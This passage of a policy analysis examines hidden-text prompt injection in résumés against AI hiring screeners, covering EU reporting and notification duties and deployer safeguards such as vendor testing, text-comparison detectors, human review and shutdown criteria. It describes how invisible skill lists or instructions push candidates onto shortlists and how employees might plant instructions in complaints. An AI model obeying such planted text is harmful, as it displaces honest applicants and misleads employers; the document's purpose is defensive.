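| Rule | Must anyone report it? | Main obstacle |
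|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably not | The tool runs online, and nobody broke into it |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Only if it led to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Nobody knows who lost out |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not | The model's developer also needs a serious incident to report |
| GDPR rules on data breaches | Probably not | Nobody stole or tampered with another person's data |

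Even if the tool came with an app, the Cyber Resilience Act would be hard to apply. Hidden text in a résumé might meet the definition of active exploitation, because accepting a résumé doesn't give the applicant permission to manipulate the employer's software. But a recital, which guides how courts read the law, describes active exploitation as a "security breach" and gives weak login checks as an example. A hidden list of skills may not fit that description, because it doesn't open an account or expose any data.

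The Act's definition of a severe incident looks more promising, because it includes harm to a product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions, and ranking is an important function of a ranking tool. But the same recital describes severe incidents as attacks on the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance.

The duty to report also depends on who finds the weakness. If a tester had found it before any applicant used it, the vendor wouldn't have had to report it, because the Act exempts discoveries made in good faith. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* likewise notes that companies don't have to report even a previously unknown vulnerability unless there is evidence of malicious use.

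Only the third kind of serious incident under Article 73, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, could apply here. If most of the displaced applicants were women, the tool might have led to unlawful discrimination, which the provider would have to report. Harm that fell on applicants at random would be unfair but probably wouldn't breach those obligations. The provider can't tell which happened until it reconstructs the shortlists, but Article 73 requires an investigation only after a serious incident. The Act's separate duty to monitor systems after sale should close part of this gap, since it requires the provider to keep collecting data on how the tool performs.

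Article 20 of the AI Act is a better fit. A provider with reason to believe that its system breaches the Act must correct it immediately and inform the deployers. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must inform the authorities. Neither duty requires an identified victim. But the provider could argue that its tool met Article 15's "appropriate" level of security despite the hidden text, and that it therefore had nothing to correct or disclose.

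These laws work best when an event is easy to recognise. After a break-in, a company can often identify the stolen records, and a person injured by a machine knows they were hurt. In the hiring case, the software runs normally, the attacker is someone the employer invited to apply, and the victim receives an ordinary rejection.

A better rule would require a report when reliable evidence shows that people changed decisions by manipulating their own documents, even if nobody can yet name a victim. The first report could give the period, the number of decisions and the file types involved. Authorities could then warn other employers that use the same tool while the provider works out who lost an interview.

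### Customers: what the instructions should say

From December 2027, Article 13 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to come with instructions for deployers. These instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, and describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower them. For a résumé-screening tool, those circumstances clearly include hidden text in résumés.

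In its instructions, a provider might report that in tests on 500 PDF résumés, a hidden list of skills moved 12% of rejected candidates onto the shortlist. It might add that it didn't test Word files and that the figure applies to the version released in March. An employer could then decide to accept only PDFs, or to have a recruiter check the shortlisted files. An employer would learn almost nothing from a warning that "unusual formatting may affect results". The provider could share these test results without including the text of any successful attack.

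Companies' existing documents are less helpful. Anthropic's precise attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 don't show whether a hidden list of skills could change a ranking. Google clearly advises against automated moderation with Perspective, but the advice doesn't include how often people can evade the filter.

The hireEZ study comes closest to what an employer needs. It shows how accurately the company's detector finds hidden text, but not how much missed text changes the rankings. An employer needs both figures to estimate how many interviews might go to the wrong people.

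The AI Act also covers cases where one company turns another's general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to screen applicants, for example, can become the legal provider of the hiring system. The Act already required the chatbot's original provider to cooperate and share necessary information. The Omnibus specifies that, where relevant, this includes telling the employer about "known limitations and failure modes" and giving it access for testing. But the original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A ban in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer without the information, even if the original provider knows that many employers ignore the ban.

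If a software company builds the screening tool on another company's model, the two must agree in writing on what information the model's developer will provide. The Omnibus made breaches of both duties punishable by fines. Developers of general-purpose models must already give companies that build on their models documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. This documentation should cover a general weakness to planted instructions, but the developer can't say how a particular screening tool extracts text from a PDF.

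### Affected people: told about the AI but not the manipulation

From December 2027, an employer must tell applicants if it uses a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about them. A rejected applicant may also be able to request an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Other transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They cover telling people that they are dealing with AI and marking AI-made content. None of these rules requires a company to tell anyone that a third party manipulated the result.

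The law on stolen personal data is much stricter. Under the GDPR, a company must report a data breach to the authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected, without undue delay, what happened, what the likely consequences are and what it is doing about them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting reports to the authority to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Every American state also has a law on breach notices.

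If one applicant's hidden text makes a screening tool reveal other applicants' names, home addresses and bank details, the employer would probably have to notify those applicants. If the hidden text instead causes one of them to lose an interview, the employer can stay silent, although many people would consider the lost interview worse.

A notice helps most while the person can still act on it. An applicant could ask the employer to reconsider before it fills the job, and someone who booked a hotel because of a planted recommendation might still be able to cancel. Even a late notice could help a person bring a claim, since the employer and the provider hold nearly all the evidence. Companies that expect to send such notices also have a reason to fix their systems first.

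### Whom to notify when nobody is sure who lost

Employers can reasonably object that they don't know whom to tell. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, ten get interviews, and three of those ten had hidden text in their résumés. The employer runs the ranking 100 times with the hidden text and 100 times without it. With the text, each of the three always makes the shortlist, and without it, each does so in 20% of the runs. The manipulators therefore took an average of

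3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4 places.

Because the shortlist always has ten places, removing the text must raise the honest applicants' chances by the same total. If the 2.4 places would have gone to three or four clear runners-up, the employer can write to them. If those places are spread evenly over 40 people who came close, each lost a 6% chance of an interview. The employer could write to all 40, but about 38 would probably have missed out anyway.

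A rule could require personal notices only for losses above a threshold, such as 20 percentage points, and a public notice for smaller losses. The GDPR already allows a public announcement when contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. An employer could post the notice on its careers page, listing the job title and the dates of the affected applications.

Notices could also cause needless alarm if the presence of hidden text were enough to trigger them. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, as in the hireEZ data, the chance that a job with 200 applicants attracts at least one is

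1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 87%.

Applicants would receive so many warnings that they would soon ignore them, and most would concern manipulation that had changed nothing. Companies should therefore have to warn applicants only when there is evidence that the manipulative text probably changed a decision.

Finding out who should get the notices costs much more than sending them. If it costs one cent to score a résumé, the 200 runs in the example cost €2,000, which a small employer might find excessive for one vacancy. The provider is better placed to run the test, because it has the software and may have to repeat the same test for many customers.

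The more serious risk is that a duty to notify would discourage employers from checking for hidden text, since they have nothing to report if they never find any. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar weakness, because its deadlines start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of a problem. A law could require employers or providers to check a sample of shortlists regularly, whether or not anyone has complained. It could also copy the Act's provision that reporting alone doesn't increase a company's liability, though the company would still be liable for its original carelessness.

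AI search companies may find it easier to identify the people affected. If a service keeps its users' past conversations, it can search them for answers that cited a planted page and add a correction. It shouldn't start storing everyone's questions just to make these corrections, because the loss of privacy could outweigh the benefit. The need for a warning also depends on how serious the falsehood is. Few people would want a warning about a made-up ranking of hot-dog eaters, but someone who received false advice about a medicine needs to know quickly, even if the company isn't certain they relied on it.

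## What should an organisation do before it relies on such a system?

Suppose a county council advertises 100 jobs a year, gets 100 applications for each and interviews ten people per job. It has bought a tool that scores résumés with another company's language model, which the council can't retrain. The council can choose what to leave to the tool, what text to give it, which applications staff check and when to stop using the tool.

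*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a voluntary standard (EN 304 223) from the European standards body ETSI, is a useful starting point. ETSI developed it from the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), published by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT. The UK government plans to update the code to match the standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is also voluntary but more general, and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

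The ETSI standard sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't mention attackers who adapt to a defence. Some of its measures have experimental support, while others are only accepted practice:

| Measure | In the ETSI standard | Evidence that it limits manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| List who might attack and how | Required | Accepted practice |
| Test the tool before using it | Required | Good: results differ greatly between products |
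| Compare visible and extracted text | Only general checks on inputs | Good for hidden text, none for visible lies |
| Have people review results | Must be verified if it serves as a safeguard | Mixed |
| Keep logs | Required | Accepted practice |
| Offer an appeal | Not covered | Accepted practice |
| Be able to return to a working state | Recommended | Accepted practice |

### What the model may settle alone

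The council should let the tool suggest a reading order but not reject anyone. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The share is probably higher if we count companies whose recruiters never open low-ranked applications.

Some requirements can be checked without a language model. If a job requires a driving licence, the council can ask about it on the application form and let ordinary software check the answer. An applicant can still lie, but nothing they write can make the software waive the requirement.

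A benefits agency that pays everyone who qualifies can instead let the model approve small claims and have a person review every proposed refusal. If a claimant then manipulated the model successfully, only the agency would lose money, whereas an undeserved interview at the council takes a place from another applicant.

### Who gains, and what text they control

Applicants control their résumés, cover letters and certificates. A recruitment agency that earns a fee for each placement may control the file it forwards. If the tool also looks candidates up online, anyone who can edit the pages it finds can influence the score.

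The list changes with the task, so the council needs a new one if it starts using its tool to summarise complaints. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* warns that an employee could hide instructions in a workplace complaint, telling the AI to treat the allegations as credible.

The ETSI standard requires this kind of analysis, but its examples are poisoned training data and two ways of extracting private information from a model. A council that worked only through those examples would overlook instructions hidden in white text in a résumé, although the standard's introduction mentions this type of attack, called indirect prompt injection.

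The council should also note which claims it can check elsewhere, because people are poor at spotting altered documents. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026), participants knew that AI might have altered some of the doctors' notes, but they identified only 125 of 348 altered notes (36%), and more than half of the notes they flagged were unaltered. Confirming a degree with the university is more reliable than having a recruiter look harder at the certificate, and the council only has to do this for the 100 people it intends to hire.

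### What to ask the vendor

Mintz advises employers to ask vendors how they defend against hidden text and text embedded in images. The council should also ask for test results that cover the whole product, not just the model. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) tested seven commercial AI services and found that all of them could take in text that differed from the visible page. The software that reads the file mattered more than the model, so the same model can be safer in one product than in another.

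The testers should have known about the product's defences and had many attempts to get round them. If a vendor reports that *n* independent attacks all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

at the usual 95% confidence level. That is about 14% for 20 attacks and 1% for 300. Even 300 failures reveal little about a new kind of attack.

The council should also ask the vendor how many honest applicants lose an interview when one, three or ten of 100 applicants manipulate their résumés at once. The vendor should report this figure rather than the average gain in rank, which shrank in Baxi and colleagues' experiment as more people manipulated. It should give the same figure for a round in which nobody cheats and the defences are on.

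ETSI requires deployers to test a system before they use it and recommends independent testers. A council may not be able to afford a specialist, but it can run a simple test on résumés from a completed recruitment round. Staff remove the names, add hidden lists of relevant skills to a few low-ranked résumés and check whether the system then ranks them higher. This tests for the most common trick but not for what a skilled attacker could do.

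The contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, keep the same version throughout each recruitment round, and provide access to the extracted text. It should also give the council the right to test the product and to return to an earlier version. The ETSI standard requires developers to tell deployers about threats they can't resolve, so the council can ask for a written list of those threats before it signs.

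### Comparing the page with the extracted text

The council can reduce the risk from hidden text by having the tool read an image of each page, which shows roughly what a person sees. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* claims that the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, does this with Word and PDF files and therefore never receives invisible text. This is a vendor's description of its own product, so a buyer should test the claim.

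Reading only the image protects the score but doesn't reveal who hid something. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that a detector that checks only the image may miss content hidden in the file, while one that checks only the file's text may miss an attack in the image. The council should therefore score the visible text and separately compare it with the text in the file.

*PhantomLint* makes part of this comparison. It searches a document for phrases that resemble instructions to a model, then checks whether they are visible on the page. It gave a false alarm on about 0.09% of the research papers accepted by one conference. If the rate were the same for résumés, the council would get about nine false alarms from its 10,000 applications. But it looks only for instructions, which were rare in hireEZ's résumés. The council needs a tool that reports any substantial difference, whatever the hidden words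 are.

### What to do with a flagged applicant

At hireEZ's rates, a rule-based detector would flag about 100 of the council's applicants a year, and about 14 of them would not have hidden any text on purpose. Automatic rejection would exclude those 14 people, along with anyone whose CV writer hid text without telling them.

Differences between a page and its extracted text can have legitimate causes. Liu and Ming note that PDF files store text separately from its appearance partly to help with searching, copying and accessibility. A rule that rejected every mismatch might exclude someone who had prepared a file for a screen reader. Not all deliberately hidden text is an attempt to get the job. *PhantomLint* found CVs with hidden requests for something irrelevant, which would disrupt an AI screener but hardly help the applicant.

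Removing hidden text before scoring is a better default, and the council should do this for every application because a detector will miss some hidden text. A person should also check flagged files, because the software may have removed visible text.

The council can then question only the flagged applicants who still make the shortlist. If they are shortlisted at the usual rate of one in ten, the council would send about ten emails a year. It could quote the hidden text in each email, ask how it got there and request a clean copy. The interview panel doesn't need to know about the flag unless the answer raises a real concern.

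If the tool scores only visible text, applicants have little to gain from hiding instructions, and the council can say so in its job advertisements. One could reasonably object that only deleting the hidden text is too lenient, because applicants lose nothing by trying and stories of success will encourage them. Ohio Employer Law Blog repeats one from Reddit, in which a man said he got an interview within 24 hours of adding hidden instructions, though nobody knows whether they were the reason. The council can still reject anyone who invented a qualification, and anyone who admits trying to give the tool instructions after the advertisement prohibited it.

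### How often reviewers follow bad advice

Mintz calls meaningful human review "the single most important safeguard". Experiments suggest that it often fails, and in more than one way.

Wilson and colleagues had 528 people, mostly without much hiring experience, choose three of five candidates in four minutes. Four of the five were about equally qualified. Participants showed no racial preference without AI advice or with balanced advice. When a simulated AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants favoured the same group about 90% of the time. The advice strongly influenced even people who rated it as poor.

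Participants had little reason to disagree with the AI when the candidates were equal, so the 90% figure doesn't show that people would accept an obviously weaker candidate. But candidates near a cut-off are often close to equal, so the result is still relevant to the council. The time limit may also have affected participants' choices. In 15% of the original rounds, they chose the fifth candidate, who was clearly unqualified and whom the AI never recommended.

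Reviewers also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave wrong advice in a quarter of the trials. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice but also 28% of the correct advice, so they were right in at most 64% of trials, compared with 75% for the AI alone. Richer displays didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Between two versions of the display, people went from following 68% of the correct advice to 77%, but from overriding 44% of the wrong advice to 35%.

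Suppose a tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and reviewers overturn a share *w* of its wrong recommendations and *c* of its right ones. If each reversal of a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, review improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)*w* > *ac*.

If a tool is right 95% of the time and reviewers catch half its errors, they can overturn at most 2.6% of its correct recommendations before they add more errors than they fix. If it is right only 60% of the time, the limit is 33%. Review is therefore most useful where the tool is often wrong.

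*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found that both people at the US Military Academy and members of the general public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Just warning recruiters not to trust the tool may therefore lead them to reject correct advice instead of accepting wrong advice. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, which discusses teachers who defer to AI, a researcher says people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail.

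Expertise gives people only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI suggested a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and lay participants 76%. Some would have been wrong anyway, but people who saw no AI suggestions did better.

### Why reading the summary isn't enough

Suppose an applicant adds a false claim of ten years' experience managing budgets in invisible text. The tool's summary presents that experience as if it were real. A recruiter who reads only the summary can't discover the hidden text, however careful they are, because nothing in the summary shows that the claim came from invisible words.

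The recruiter has a chance of catching the error only if they open the original page and look for the claim. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), which covers England and Wales, warns about white text and tells judges that they "must always read the underlying documents". The council should likewise require its staff to read the original documents of anyone they consider for an interview.

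The tool can make this check easier by linking each claim in its summary to a place on the visible page, so that a claim with no such place would stand out. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. A recruiter can find a highlighted line in seconds but may not have time to search a four-page résumé for it.

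### What makes review more effective

Recruiters should read the original and record their own verdict before they see the score. *AI Watchdog* reports that committing to a judgement first reduces over-reliance more reliably than explanations do. It doesn't always work. Three attempts to make people think before accepting AI advice failed in a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence risk.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives some encouragement. Pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 cases (about 7%). That rate is low partly because the AI was right in some of the 560 cases. The AI's advice also led them to correct only 29 errors, so on this measure it did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make them switch more often, but it made their errors larger.

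Disagreeing with the tool should be as easy as agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If a recruiter has to write a paragraph to overrule the score but can accept it with one click, the council is encouraging them to accept it.

The council also needs to measure how well its reviewers perform. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that human review is "not a cost-free oracle" and recommends comparing people working alone with people who see AI predictions, both with and without supporting evidence. The council could do this with old applications, including some for which the system's recommendation was wrong, and count the errors that reviewers catch and the good recommendations they overturn. The same paper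 cites a study of 15 companies in which managers who overruled a hiring test more often tended to make worse hires.

Regular test cases might also keep recruiters alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance, an effect driven by the more experienced recruiters. This is not a reason to buy a worse tool, but recruiters get little practice in noticing errors when a tool is nearly always right.

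### Which applications to read

Recruiters should read all ten shortlisted applications for each job, because any successful manipulators will be among them. If *k* manipulators enter the shortlist and the tool ranks everyone else as before, the applicants they displaced will be in the next *k* places. With 100 applicants and hidden text in 1% of résumés, the chance of more than three manipulators is only about 2%, so places 11 to 13 will nearly always include everyone who lost an interview to hidden text.

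The tool also makes ordinary mistakes, and manipulation may be more common for some jobs, so the council might read the applications ranked 11 to 20. It should add ten chosen at random from the remaining 80. Reading these 20 applications at three minutes each would take an hour per job, or 100 hours a year.

The random sample shows what the tool misses further down the ranking, which an employer would not find by reading only the applications near the cut-off. Over a year, the sample covers 1,000 of the 8,000 lowest-ranked applications. If 20 of those 1,000 people deserved an interview, the best estimate is that 160 of the 8,000 did, with a plausible range of about 100 to 250.

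A more targeted check could find victims faster. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5% of decisions with the strongest signs of bias found 55% of the harmed candidates, while reviewing a random 5% found 6%. The council could score each résumé with and without its hidden text and review those with the largest differences first. The audit tested for bias, so the method may not work as well for manipulation.

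### Records and appeals

For each application, the council should keep the original file, the extracted text, the visible text, both scores, the reviewer's first verdict, and the model's version and instructions. ETSI requires logs of what the system and its users do, but if a log records only the final score, the council can't tell whether hidden text changed it.

If the council scores each résumé both ways on the day, it will not have to reconstruct the result after the vendor has replaced the model. At one cent per score, the second score would cost €100 a year. The council should also set a date for deleting the records.

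If staff find that hidden text has worked, Ohio Employer Law Blog advises them to stop the affected process, preserve the evidence and work out what the AI recommended. For the council, stopping the process can mean pausing one appointment rather than the whole system. Reading all 100 applications for that job by hand would take about five hours.

Rejected applicants should be able to ask for a new reading by someone who hasn't seen the score. When applicants upload a file, the council can also show them the text it has extracted and ask them to correct any errors. An applicant whose CV writer hid a list of skills in the file could then remove it. These precautions are sensible, but they haven't been tested as defences.

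### When to switch the system off

The council should decide what would make it stop using the tool before anyone has a reason to defend it. It might suspend the tool if any of the following happens:

- hidden text changes who gets more than ten of the year's 1,000 interviews;
- the vendor changes the model without notice;
- reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors.

These limits are matters of judgement, and a hospital or court might choose stricter ones. A named person should have the authority to act on them without asking the department that bought the tool.

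The council also needs a way to keep hiring if the tool becomes unusable. ETSI recommends being able to restore a "known good state", which could be an earlier version of the tool that passed the council's tests. If no such version is available, staff will have to read every application, which takes 500 hours a year. The checks described here, which include reading the shortlisted applications, already take about 150 of those hours. Before it signs the contract, the council should plan for the other 350, or about ten weeks of one person's work.
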